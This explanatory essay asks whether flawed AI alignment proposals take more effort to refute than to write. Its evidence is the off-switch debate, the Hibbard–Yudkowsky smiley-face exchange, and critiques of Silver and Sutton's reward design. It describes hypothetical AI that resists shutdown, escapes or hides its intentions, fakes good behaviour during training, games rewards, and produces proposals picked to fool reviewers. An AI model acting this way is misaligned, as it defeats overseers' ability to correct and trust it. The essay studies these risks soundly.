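# The asymmetry between proposing and refuting flawed AI alignment schemes

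## What is the claimed asymmetry?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Nobody yet knows how to do this for systems far more capable than people, though many people have suggested ways. Some alignment researchers complain that a newcomer can write down a flawed plan in minutes, while an expert may need hours to show what is wrong with it. If they are right, weak plans take up the time of the few people who could be working on better ones.

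The suggestion that we should just turn an AI off if it starts to misbehave fits in one sentence. AISafety.info, a website where specialists and volunteers answer common questions about AI risk, takes four paragraphs and four footnotes to reply to it in *Why can't we just turn the AI off*. To show that the suggestion fails, an expert has to answer several questions.

A machine with no fear of death could still resist being switched off. AISafety.info compares it to a parent who cares nothing for their own life but deeply about their child's. The parent would still fight off a killer, because a dead parent cannot protect the child. Similarly, an AI system that pursues a goal has a reason to resist if being off would stop it from reaching the goal. It might succeed if it is capable enough to copy itself, escape over the internet or hide its intentions. Researchers call a system corrigible if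 it works with human attempts to correct it, and they do not know how to build one even in simple cases of goal-directed AI.

The objection also applies only to powerful systems that pursue goals. A calculator never resists anything, and AISafety.info concedes in a footnote that one could argue the same of some modern language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can write and assess prose. People disagree about whether future AI will be powerful and pursue goals. According to AISafety.info's *What is AI alignment?*, some argue that very capable systems will systematically steer the world toward outcomes, while others argue that this won't happen by default or can't happen at all. An expert responding to a one-sentence suggestion therefore ends up having to address an unresolved dispute.

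A four-paragraph refutation does not appear to take hours to write. Refuting the scheme may take hours if the proposer has a rejoinder to each paragraph.

### Alignment proposals and loss functions

People use the word "alignment" to mean two different things. For present-day chatbots, according to AISafety.info's *AI’s goals may not match ours*, it generally means controlling visible behaviour, such as stopping the system from producing slurs or advice on hiding a corpse. Companies mostly manage this, though users sometimes get around the restrictions. Good behaviour under observation is not enough for a system so capable that people can't check its work. Its aims would have to be right, and stay right in circumstances very different from its training. Most of the dispute over flawed proposals concerns these more capable systems.

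Developers train an AI system rather than writing its aims into it line by line. A modern system is a very large collection of numbers, and training adjusts them a little at a time to lower a score called the loss. In the first stage of training a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicted the next word of a text. If the model gave the actual next word a probability of *p*, the loss is −ln *p*, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of about 0.7 and a probability of 1/100 gives about 4.6. After training on a vast amount of text, the model can write. Developers then usually train it further to favour answers that human raters liked.

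An alignment proposal, or scheme, describes how to build, train or use an AI system so that it is aligned. It can be a sentence or a long technical paper. Many proposals consist mainly of choosing a score that is low when things go well and training the system to minimize it.

This can fail because the score is wrong. AISafety.info gives the example of a very powerful AI whose goal is to minimise the number of cancer cases. The goal does not distinguish between a world in which doctors can cure everyone and a world with no people, since neither has any cancer cases, and killing everyone may be the more effective route. Researchers call a case like this a counterexample, meaning a described situation in which the proposal would give the wrong result.

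It can also fail when the score is right. Training favours whatever behaviour scores well during training, and according to AISafety.info, a system trained to act morally may only be pretending to, while avoiding getting caught. A sincere system and a pretending one can have the same loss, and developers can read every number inside the system without being able to tell reliably which one they have. So a proposer who has found a good definition of what people want still needs a way to train a system that sincerely follows it.

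### The usual suggestions

AISafety.info's *Aren't there easy solutions to AI alignment?* collects eight suggestions of the form "why can't we just…". The off switch is one. Here are five more, with a difficulty that each runs into:

- **Tell the AI to be friendly.** A close relative is telling it to do what's morally right, and AISafety.info's *Could we tell the AI to do what's morally right?* raises three separate problems with that. People disagree about what is right. It is hard to define the idea precisely enough to encode. And nobody knows how to make an AI pursue any particular goal safely and reliably, so even a perfect definition would leave work to do.
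- **Tell the AI to figure out what we want and then do that.** Developers already do something like this when they train systems on raters' approval, with some success. The worry is that approval is a slightly wrong criterion, and that a slightly wrong criterion ends in disaster once a system is powerful enough.
- **Don't build the AI a body.** Copying itself, escaping over the internet and hiding its intentions are all things a system could do without one.
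- **Use a more powerful AI to control the dangerous one.** Somebody then has to align the more powerful AI.
- **Solve alignment through trial and error.** This is how engineers make most things safe, but it requires that they survive the errors. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals might work against the people trying to fix it, in which case there is no second trial.

These proposals are naive in the sense that people make them without knowing the difficulties the field has already identified. The word describes the proposal, not its author, so a distinguished computer scientist can make one as easily as a student can.

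AISafety.info describes suggestions of this sort as generally agreed to be "flawed, incomplete, or hard to implement", which are different verdicts. The off switch seems more incomplete than wrong, because it would work on a corrigible AI. Its proposer can accept that verdict and still believe in off switches. The replies also depend on assumptions about what future AI will be like. Someone who thinks AI will improve gradually, with plenty of chances to correct mistakes, will regard the answer to "trial and error" as a forecast they don't share rather than a refutation.

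### Detecting, explaining and persuading

Refuting a proposal means showing that it fails, which can involve up to three tasks: detecting the flaw, explaining it, and persuading the proposer. People who complain about the effort refutation takes often don't specify which of these tasks the expert is supposed to have finished.

Detection ends when the expert knows where the plan fails. This may take seconds for a naive proposal, since the expert has seen it before. Arbital's *Don't try to solve the entire alignment problem*, a page of advice for newcomers, says that everyone in the field has already heard a dozen terrible complete solutions. Detecting the flaws in an elaborate scheme can take longer. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that alignment research involves many "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and which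 people misjudge in systematic ways. They conclude that such research will contain undetected errors. They offer no measurements and discuss only research done by AI agents, but fuzzy tasks are probably hard to check when people do them too. Quick detection is also risky, because an expert who classifies a proposal as a familiar type after ten seconds may miss the part that is new.

An objection has been explained when somebody else can follow it and check it. The expert saw the flaw at a glance by relying on background that the reader may not have. For the off switch, the reader needs the idea that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running, the idea of corrigibility, and some sense of why a calculator is a poor guide to a more powerful machine. How much of this to write out depends on the reader. The preamble to *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill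 everyone, includes the complaint that people have different ideas about why things would be fine, and that each wants a different point addressed first.

Persuasion ends when the proposer agrees, and the expert doesn't control when that happens. The proposer may say they never meant the plan to be read that way, or may offer a patch, a change that blocks one objection but leaves the underlying idea the same. Suppose the proposer of the cancer goal adds a rule against killing anyone. An AI that sterilised the whole population would obey the rule and still eventually bring cases to zero. The expert has to detect and explain that flaw too, and the proposer can then add a rule against sterilisation.

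Not everyone who rejects a proposal needs to do all three. A forum moderator deciding whether to publish a post can stop after detecting a flaw. A teacher also has to explain the flaw. A critic writing for the public has to convince fair-minded readers with no stake in the plan, but not the proposer. So for the same proposal, "it takes minutes to write and hours to refute" might be false of detection but true of persuasion. Direct measurements are scarce for all three tasks. The hours in the claim come mostly from researchers' impressions of how they spend their time.

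### Brandolini's adage

A similar complaint is well known outside AI. In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini posted on Twitter that refuting bullshit takes about ten times as much energy as producing it. He had been reading a book on the psychology of judgement and then watched a political talk show with Silvio Berlusconi, the former prime minister. People now call the remark Brandolini's law, or the bullshit asymmetry principle.

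Brandolini's law is an adage that Brandolini did not base on measurements. The ratio of effort spent refuting a claim to effort spent making it varies widely between cases. Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, spent three days checking a video of false medical claims about COVID-19 that he estimated took fifteen minutes to make. Assuming eight-hour days, the checking took nearly a hundred times as long. But people remember cases like this because the falsehood spread and somebody had to deal with it. A fair average would also include the nonsense that readers dismissed in a second, which nobody tallies.

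The adage also concerns a different kind of speech. Bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, is talk meant to persuade by someone who does not care whether it is true. Someone who sincerely proposes an off switch does care, and would presumably want to know about the flaw. That should make them easier to persuade than a propagandist, and they have no reason to keep repeating the idea once they see the problem. Applying Brandolini's factor of ten to alignment would be unfair to them and would misjudge the effort involved.

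An older version of the claim fits better. In 1845 the French economist Frédéric Bastiat complained that his opponents could state a half-truth in very few words, while he needed long, dry dissertations to show that it was incomplete. "Turn it off" is a half-truth of this kind, and the asymmetry holds even when the person proposing it is sincere.

### Three claims that people run together

The complaint about naive proposals usually combines three claims: that flawed proposals take little effort to write, that they take a lot of effort to refute, and that experts should therefore not reply to them. Any of these can be true without the others.

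A proposal that takes little effort to make can also take little effort to refute. The off switch took somebody a moment to think of, but AISafety.info now has a page about it, so an expert can answer the next person who suggests it with a link. That covers detection and explanation, at least if the proposer reads the page and doesn't come back with a patch. A proposal can also take a lot of expert time to refute but even more effort to make. For example, a research group might spend a year on a scheme and its critics three months finding the flaw.

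The total burden of refutation depends on the number of proposals as well as the ratio of refuting time to writing time. Suppose, for illustration, that a proposal takes ten minutes to write and three hours to refute, a ratio of eighteen to one. If twenty such proposals arrive in a year, answering them all takes sixty hours, which one patient person could manage. If a thousand arrive, it takes three thousand hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work for one person. The total would be smaller if many of the proposals were similar enough to share an answer.

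The advice not to reply is a judgement about how experts should spend their time, so it can't rest only on how much time and effort a refutation takes. It also depends on what the expert would otherwise have done with those three hours and on how valuable a reply is. A public answer may teach hundreds of readers besides the proposer, some newcomers with a naive first idea go on to do good research, and occasionally the outsider may be right. Someone who accepts that refutation is slow and difficult could still think that a field which has not solved its central problem should do a good deal of it. Refuting the same idea for the fiftieth time could also seem pointless to someone who thinks refutation is quick and easy.

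## Why can refuting a proposal take longer than writing it?

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed in three sentences a way to make very intelligent machines safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote *AGI Ruin*, thought the proposal would lead to catastrophe if anyone carried it out. They argued about it in public in 2003 and again in 2006, and neither persuaded the other. They argued in writing, so readers can see which parts of the debate took the most effort.

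### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiley faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed giving machines emotions that guide what they learn. He preferred this to rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because a clever enough machine would find loopholes in the rules. Developers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex ones, which would be rewarded when people are happy and penalised when they are unhappy. This is a kind of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get more reward. Hibbard had considered what could go wrong and warned, for instance, that a machine built to maximise average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people.

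Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list in May 2003 that signs of happiness are easy to fake, so a machine that valued them would be satisfied by a euphoric drug or by vast numbers of microscopic mannequins. The machine would seem to work until it had the power to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world and learn that people are happy when they have friends, freedom, food and a loving family. He said that babies start with simple values about milk, warmth and smiles, which grow into love for their mothers. He himself valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, he said, and had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

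In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that quoted the 2001 proposal. He asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. He also told an old story, which may not be true, about US Army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did perfectly on photos it had not been trained on, then did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise cloudy weather.

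Five emails followed in eleven days. In the first, on 5 June 2006, Hibbard made three complaints. He had never suggested using a network like the army's. A superintelligent machine would read faces better than people do, so smiley faces would not fool it. And in 2004 he had replaced the hard-wired part with a more flexible design that has two learning processes. The first learns to recognise who is human and who is happy, and is rewarded when people agree with its judgements. The second learns how to behave, and is rewarded when people are happy by the first one's criteria.

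Yudkowsky's reply the next day was about three times as long. He said the tank story illustrates a problem with learning from examples in general, and that Hibbard had not described an algorithm that avoids it. He also saw no relevant difference between the 2001 and 2004 versions.

In his second email, Hibbard pressed Yudkowsky to say whether it was intelligence or friendliness that reinforcement learning must fail to produce. To Hibbard, the smiley-face scenario seemed to need a machine intelligent enough to run the galaxy but unable to recognise a person. He withdrew the hard-wiring from his proposal, then listed six features that a fair test case should have. For example, the machine should keep relearning how to recognise people as they change, and it should count the dead as maximally unhappy so that it has no motive to kill unhappy people.

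Yudkowsky's case rests on an explanation he gave in the fourth email, on 12 June. He distinguished telling two things apart from classifying them. Any program can tell a smiley face from a smiling person by comparing the pixels, but the pictures don't determine whether the machine counts both as happy, which is what matters. Suppose the training examples are three human smiles, labelled positive, and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars, labelled negative. The rule "human smiles" fits these examples, but so does "human smiles and molecular smiley faces". A more intelligent machine would be no more likely to pick the rule its designers intended.

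*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a later essay on the same dispute, shows that an enormous number of rules can fit the same labelled images. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A rule answers yes or no for each image, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. Each new labelled image eliminates half of the rules that remain. After a million labelled images, 2^(2^65,536 − 1,000,000) rules still fit. Which one the machine learns depends on how it generalises, and its designers may not know how it generalises until it meets something new.

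Hibbard's last email, on 15 June, contained his best answer. He argued that people understand each other because they broadly agree about what counts as a human being, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to make the same distinction. Yudkowsky had already objected that the machine would also have to recognise agreement, and might count tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement. Hibbard did not directly address the example of the speakers. In his public *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason.

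Yudkowsky seems right that intelligence alone doesn't determine how a machine classifies things. But he showed only that a disastrous rule would fit the training examples, not that a machine would learn it. Hibbard later described a related chicken-and-egg problem in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014): it takes a powerful AI to learn human values, but a powerful AI must already know them to be ethical. It is unclear whether the emails influenced him.

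### Vague wording and missing background

Hibbard's proposal was hard to attack because he never specified a learning algorithm. Yudkowsky complained that if a proposal has no mathematical detail, its proposer can answer any criticism by saying that of course the algorithm they would use doesn't have that problem. The critic can try to refute every possible version, or write out one precise version and refute that, but then they risk being told that nobody proposed it.

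Hibbard's proposal was vague for an honest reason. He pointed out that reinforcement learning is a way of stating a problem, which many algorithms might solve. Nobody yet knew the algorithms that intelligence requires, so he could hardly have named one in 2001. Still, a reader can't derive much from a proposal that vague. Arbital advises newcomers to state an idea precisely enough that, if it is wrong, somebody can refute it today instead of waiting twenty years to see what happens.

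Precision doesn't always save the critic time, though. Yudkowsky thought Marcus Hutter's AIXI was the only existing design for a general AI rigorous enough that its inventor couldn't dodge criticism. He would have liked to use it as his example, but introducing it would have taken too much space, and in his experience most academics in AI had trouble understanding it.

Supplying the background can therefore take longer than stating the objection. In the fourth email, Yudkowsky attributed the whole disagreement to his and Hibbard's different models of intelligence. He said that such a model is very difficult to explain and that he had other work to do. But Hibbard knew the literature on reinforcement learning and cited it against Yudkowsky. When an expert says that a proposer lacks the background, the proposer may have a different theory and think the expert's background is mistaken.

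### Patches

Hibbard's six conditions are mostly patches, and Yudkowsky dismissed them as rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. He was relying on a more general argument, which Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains with a story about an AI whose goal is to make people happy.

Suppose an AI starts out telling jokes and helping landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers notice and add a 100-point penalty for doing so, so it switches to cocaine. They penalise every known drug, and it considers inventing a new one. They penalise giving people any mind-altering drug, and it plans to build a separate machine to do that. Later it plans to pay people to administer the heroin, and then to run advertisements encouraging people to take it voluntarily. After one more penalty, it goes back to helping landladies. It then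 becomes so capable that nobody can edit it against its will, and it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

An AI chooses the option *X* that scores highest on some measure *U*. The programmers dislike *X* and subtract a penalty *P* from everything they think resembles it. The AI then chooses *X*′, the highest-scoring option that *P* doesn't cover. *X*′ is usually very similar to *X*, because whatever made *X* score well also makes similar options score well.

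This happens only when the AI searches for options that score well, the programmers can't define exactly what they value, and there are too many options for them to check. In noughts and crosses, a programmer could simply ban the centre square, because no other square does the same job. In the real world, banning heroin would still leave the AI many substitutes.

In an argument over a proposal, like the one about the cancer goal, the critic has to do what the AI would do and find the nearest bad outcome the proposal still allows. To end the exchange, the critic has to show that the underlying measure is at fault, which takes much more explaining than giving another example.

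Some changes improve a proposal. A machine that keeps learning what happiness looks like can correct some errors that a hard-wired one can't, so Hibbard could reasonably argue that his 2004 version deserved its own reply. The critic has to examine each change to find out whether it is only a patch, and that takes time as well.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, questioned how widely the argument applies. In a comment on Arbital's page, he agreed that maximising a measure with ad hoc penalties looks doomed, but took this as a reason not to build AI that pursues an explicitly defined goal. He expected reasonable people mostly to explore designs that might work, or that fail for subtle reasons. When they say that unblocked strategies are "not a problem", they may mean that the argument doesn't apply to their own design. A critic who thinks they are rejecting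 the argument will spend hours explaining a point they already accept.

### One counterexample or a whole class

Yudkowsky used smiley faces to stand for every object that a machine might wrongly count as happy. Hibbard read the example as a claim about smiley faces, complained that it failed "for trivial reasons", and asked for a stronger one. Yudkowsky answered that those reasons were general.

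The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) writes in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* that newcomers often make a similar mistake. They respond to a counterexample by saying that this particular failure isn't very likely, without asking what else would go wrong for the same reason. They may well be right about that failure, but if a plan can fail in 200 independent ways, each with a probability of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. The chance might be even higher with an AI that searches for high-scoring options, since it looks for the failures instead of finding them by chance.

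A critic can state a vivid counterexample quickly, but has to argue separately for how large a class of failures it represents. Critics can also be too confident about the size of that class. One commenter on Wentworth's post worried that researchers abandon ideas because they aren't guaranteed to work, when perhaps no idea ever will be.

### The missing experiment

In most of engineering, two people who disagree about a design can build it and test it. AI developers routinely do this, in what *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) calls "the usual agent debugging loop". They train a system, watch what it does, and if they don't like the result, switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. For example, when an AI playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners drove in circles to collect points, its developers could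 have changed the reward so that it followed the course.

Steven Byrnes, who has worked for years on aligning reinforcement-learning systems, expects this loop to keep working for a while and then fail catastrophically, once a system is capable enough to avoid being switched off. If he is right, nobody can safely test his prediction by experiment.

People can still disagree about a proposal after testing it on weaker systems. Hibbard thought the failure of a primitive army neural network proved nothing about a superintelligence. Yudkowsky expected a dangerous machine to behave well while it was weak, so a successful trial would not have reassured him.

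Wentworth thinks that people ask too readily for an official experiment when they already have plenty of evidence from similar cases. That evidence is harder to explain to someone else, and he suspects that people mistake this difficulty for uncertainty. In 2022, twenty-one years after Hibbard's proposal, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope replied that it is very difficult to reason correctly without experiments. His example was almost the same as Hibbard's. He thought that rewarding an AI for making you smile was a terrible idea that would probably fail, but he had never seen a clear, mechanistic reason why it had to. Without an experiment, refutation takes longer, and it is less certain that the expert is right.

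### A recent case, measured in words

Byrnes was replying to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), a book chapter by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton predict that AI systems will learn mainly from their own experience and will surpass people by doing so. They also sketch a way to keep such systems under users' control. A neural network would compute the reward from measurable signals, choosing signals that suit the user's goal. It might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken for "improve my fitness", or use exam results for "help me learn Spanish". Users would say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward accordingly.

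The design resembles Hibbard's 2004 design, since in both, people's feedback shapes the reward, which shapes behaviour. Byrnes's objections resemble Yudkowsky's. An AI could raise the fitness score by forcing the user to exercise forever, or by strapping the step counter to a paint shaker. It could also force people to give it good feedback.

The plan takes up about 220 words of a 460-word passage on where rewards come from. Silver and Sutton spend about 355 more on the safety benefits they expect from learning by experience. Byrnes's reply is about 6,700 words long without its footnotes, and about 4,300 of those make the technical case against the plan. The ratio depends a good deal on what one counts:

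| What counts as the proposal | Words | Technical case (4,300 words) | Whole reply (6,700 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan alone | 220 | 20 times as long | 30 times as long |
| The passage on rewards | 460 | 9 times as long | 15 times as long |
| The passage and the safety benefits | 815 | 5 times as long | 8 times as long |

By any of these measures the reply is several times as long as the proposal. More than half of its technical case is background that Byrnes gives before he turns to the plan. His central objection to letting feedback adjust the reward takes fewer than a hundred words. He argues that if every reward the network could choose leads to dangerous behaviour, choosing among them cleverly doesn't help. Byrnes says that alignment researchers understood nearly all of this fifteen years earlier. He probably saw the flaw quickly and wrote most of the reply for readers who hadn't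 seen it.

Word counts don't measure how many hours anyone worked. Silver and Sutton's 220 words draw on decades of research, and Byrnes partly copied some passages from his own earlier posts. A chatty blog post also probably takes less time per word than a book chapter. The longer word count for Byrnes's reply includes an epilogue about Silver's and Sutton's attitudes to the risk, which the refutation doesn't need. This is also a single case, and like Yates's three days of fact-checking, it stands out because somebody went to the trouble of a long reply.

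The counts don't show that the refutation succeeded, either. Silver and Sutton offer "one approach that may meet" the requirements and concede that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed. Byrnes has a strong case against the plan as a solution, but the claim that something along these lines may help is harder to refute.

### What a refutation might cost

Nobody seems to have timed the stages of a refutation, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose a proposal takes 2 hours to write. An expert needs 0.25 hours to find the flaw and 4 hours to explain it to someone without the background. The proposer then offers two patches, and each takes the expert 1.5 hours to answer. The full refutation takes 0.25 + 4 + 2 × 1.5 = 7.25 hours.

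| The expert stops after | Expert's hours so far | Compared with writing |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the flaw | 0.25 | One eighth |
| Explaining it | 4.25 | 2.1 times |
| Answering the first patch | 5.75 | 2.9 times |
| Answering the second patch | 7.25 | 3.6 times |

Refuting the proposal takes longer than writing it mainly because of the four hours of explanation. If the proposer knew the field well enough to follow a half-hour explanation and accepted it, the expert would spend 45 minutes in total, much less than the time it took to write the proposal.

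The model also leaves out the time the proposer spends on the patches. If each takes ten minutes to think of, the proposer has spent 2 hours and 20 minutes by the end, and the overall ratio falls from 3.6 to 3.1. But each patch takes up nine times as much of the expert's time as the proposer's, so with these numbers the exchange becomes more lopsided the longer it continues.

The asymmetry therefore depends on whether the expert has to give the proposer an explanation. People who say that checking an idea is easier than inventing one are usually thinking of detecting a flaw, which in this example takes one-eighth as long as writing the proposal. Wentworth similarly argues that researchers choosing what to work on can drop an unpromising idea without proving that it fails. A grant reviewer who may reject the proposal without comment spends fifteen minutes on it. If the funder requires reasons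 that the applicant can follow, the same reviewer spends more than twice as long as the applicant spent writing it.

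## Is it not easier to check an idea than to invent one?

In many fields, checking an answer takes much less work than finding one. If alignment is one of those fields, an expert should usually be able to judge a proposal in less time than it took to devise, and the complaint that flawed proposals take more work to refute than to produce looks backwards.

### Puzzles with answers that are easy to check

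The number 8,633 is the product of two primes. Finding them by trying each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) takes 24 divisions, but checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can check the factors in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible.

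Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a site like Instagram. A team of engineers needs years to write the code, but people can quickly check whether the site works.

NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose answers a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly, which is the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that people generalize too far from this conjecture, because it covers only problems whose answers are easy to check. He gives the example of a program that eventually halts. Anyone can write one, but no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it halts.

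One of Wentworth's commenters gave a similar example from factoring. Multiplying two large primes takes a moment, but someone who sees only the result has to factor it to confirm that it is the product of exactly two primes. Checking becomes easy if whoever made the number also provides the primes. Another commenter thought Wentworth's example failed for this reason, because the programmer should supply a proof that the program halts, and the checker can send the program back if the proof is too hard to follow.

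How hard an idea is to check depends on what its proposer supplies. A one-sentence alignment proposal usually comes with no argument that it would work, so an expert who takes it seriously has to construct the argument before checking it.

### One error is enough

An expert can reject a scheme with a single counterexample, whereas confirming it means showing that it gives an acceptable result in every situation it will meet. Elliot Temple, drawing on Karl Popper, has built a philosophy called Critical Fallibilism around this point. In *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms* (2026), he says that an aeroplane can crash because of one mistake in its engine, however many good features it has.

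Temple calls a criticism decisive if nobody can consistently accept both the criticism and the idea. He judges an idea only in relation to a purpose. "Go to McDonald's for a burger" succeeds as a way to get lunch, but fails if the lunch must be gluten-free. By that standard, an off switch can succeed for a chatbot but fail for a superintelligent system.

Temple rejects Brandolini's law because he thinks one relevant error is enough to refute an idea, however much work went into it, according to the entry on *Brandolini's Law* in an online glossary of his philosophy. In his view, people wrongly imagine that each argument for an idea adds points to its score and that a critic has to take away at least as many. If someone makes a claim without support, the critic can simply ask for a source. He concedes that critics can't always find a clear counterexample, and that a liar who makes up sources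 can force them to do real research.

He also advises critics to make their criticisms broad enough to reuse. "Buns have gluten" rules out Burger King and Wendy's as well as McDonald's. Similarly, an alignment researcher might object that a plan relies on people correcting a system capable enough to deceive them. That objection counts against the off switch, trial and error, and rewards based on user feedback. The researcher works out the objection once, but must still check whether it applies to each new plan.

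A commenter objected that critics can be wrong too, and that people can patch a theory to deal with an objection. Temple replied that a decisive criticism needn't be infallible. A buyer who wants four bedrooms can rule out a house with three, even though they might have miscounted.

Alignment researchers often disagree about whether a scheme has the flaw a critic describes. Yudkowsky's smiley-face objection would be decisive against Hibbard's machine if the machine would count smiley faces as happy people, but Hibbard denied that it would. Many objections also show only that a scheme might fail. That is enough to refute a scheme meant to guarantee safety, but not a plan like Silver and Sutton's, which they say only "may" work.

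### Can people recognise good alignment research?

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, published the essay *A minimal viable product for alignment*. He proposed building an AI system just good enough at alignment research, and just aligned enough, to help work out how to align more capable systems. People would have to judge the research it produced. Leike wrote that he found it a lot easier to tell whether an alignment idea is promising than to come up with a good one, and he wondered what the best of a million ideas from a future language model would look like. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he made the same claim about academic research in general.

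Wentworth replied to the 2022 essay that people who select the ideas that look best to a reviewer will also select ideas that fool the reviewer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once someone optimises for it. He thought evaluation was easy only in fields like mathematics and physics, where researchers have found robust definitions of the things they study. Alignment, in his view, doesn't have such definitions yet. Christiano answered that even a robust definition is much easier to recognise than to invent. He put alignment somewhere between mathematics and subjects that rest on complicated judgements.

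Leike pointed out that if evaluating proposals is no easier than producing them, people are in trouble even if they do all the research themselves. Whoever found a good scheme would struggle to convince others to use it. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, thought people would instead be too easily convinced, because they tend to accept informal arguments that look good but contain hidden flaws. He said that stating the argument formally wouldn't help much, since somebody would still have to argue informally that the formal concepts match what people care about. If Dai is right, a flawed proposal can win supporters as well as take up experts' time.

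Christiano thought there was basically no question that good cryptosystems are easier to recognise than to invent. Dai offered AES, a widely used encryption standard, as a counterexample. Nobody can yet prove that AES is secure, and Dai guessed that designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning what attacks a cipher must withstand.

Dai was counting the effort of learning how to check, while Christiano seems to have meant the effort of checking for someone who already knows how. The same distinction applies to experts who can spot the flaw in a naive proposal at a glance after years of study.

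Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, illustrated Wentworth's worry with made-up numbers. Suppose that 2^200 possible proposals of a certain length would look promising to a human reviewer, and that 2^100 of these are correct. A system that picks a promising-looking proposal at random then has a 2^−100 chance of picking a correct one, or about one in 10^30. More careful reviewing would help, but perhaps not enough. One guess in the discussion was that 2^150 proposals would still look persuasive after Christiano had thought for five years, which would leave about 10^15 persuasive proposals for every correct one.

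Christiano objected that the same calculation would also rule out human research, since most of the persuasive documents a person could write are wrong too. But people who are trying to find the truth don't choose documents at random, as Kwa himself had said. His calculation applies to a search for whatever convinces the reviewer. A newcomer's naive proposal may contain honest mistakes, but nobody chose it from an astronomical number of candidates for its power to mislead, so its flaws should be much easier to find.

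Leike partly agreed. He thought unaided reviewers were unlikely to catch every bad proposal, but was more optimistic about reviewers with AI assistants to point out flaws. Rejecting some good proposals would matter less, because an AI system could generate more.

### Buying work that you can't judge

Wentworth later traced most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI to this question, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He says that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it in depth, he would usually find flaws he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. For example, his neck has often become sore because his chair, desk and screen made him hold it at an awkward angle. Companies have little incentive to fix faults that customers don't notice when they buy. Wentworth expects people who outsource alignment research to AI to miss flaws in the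 same way, because they don't understand what they want or know what to look for.

A commenter replied that people gain hugely from deferring to others, and that much of civilisation depends on it. A company that hires a lawyer usually benefits, even if nobody there could have written the contract or found its weak points.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments on Wentworth's post that Wentworth was arguing against the wrong claim, because checking an idea can be hard and still be easier than inventing one. Shah said he didn't much care whether his refrigerator had hidden flaws, unless building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them.

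Wentworth and Christiano had disagreed in a similar way under the 2022 post on verification. Christiano said that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one. Wentworth replied that this is only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one meant a death sentence, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that if including an error meant a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either.

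Christiano and Shah seem right that checking usually takes less work than doing the job yourself. Wentworth's more worrying point is that checking may still not be good enough. In a reply to another critic, he said that a single property is enough to cause trouble if people need it to survive and can't easily check for it. A bad chair is a smaller problem, because its owner eventually gets a sore neck and can buy another. One commenter listed technologies, including zeppelins and hydrogenated vegetable oil, that people had to build and sell before they discovered their flaws. People might not get to correct a mistake about a superintelligent system after the fact.

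### Experiments, proofs and just thinking about it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people are better at evaluating some kinds of research than others. Evaluation is easiest when they only need to see whether a number, such as a model's loss, has improved. They also have a good record in what he calls normal science, where they can run experiments or check the mathematics. He is much less confident about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by "just thinking about it". His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where people have reached much less consensus.

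Much of alignment research is experimental, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating it. He suggests automating experimental research first and using it to find better ways to evaluate conceptual research. But most naive proposals about superintelligent systems, and most objections to them, are conceptual in his sense, so experts have to judge these proposals by the method he trusts least. He also notes that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so the verdict on a proposal may depend on which expert gives it.

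People can also judge a piece of work by how it came about. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook can still consider the reputations of the professors who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it. Carlsmith thinks this helps reviewers more with research done by humans than with research done by AIs, because they often have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do good work. An expert who ignores a proposal because its author hasn't read the literature is using the same sort of evidence. This takes seconds and may be a reasonable guess, but it doesn't refute the proposal, because the expert hasn't found a flaw in it.

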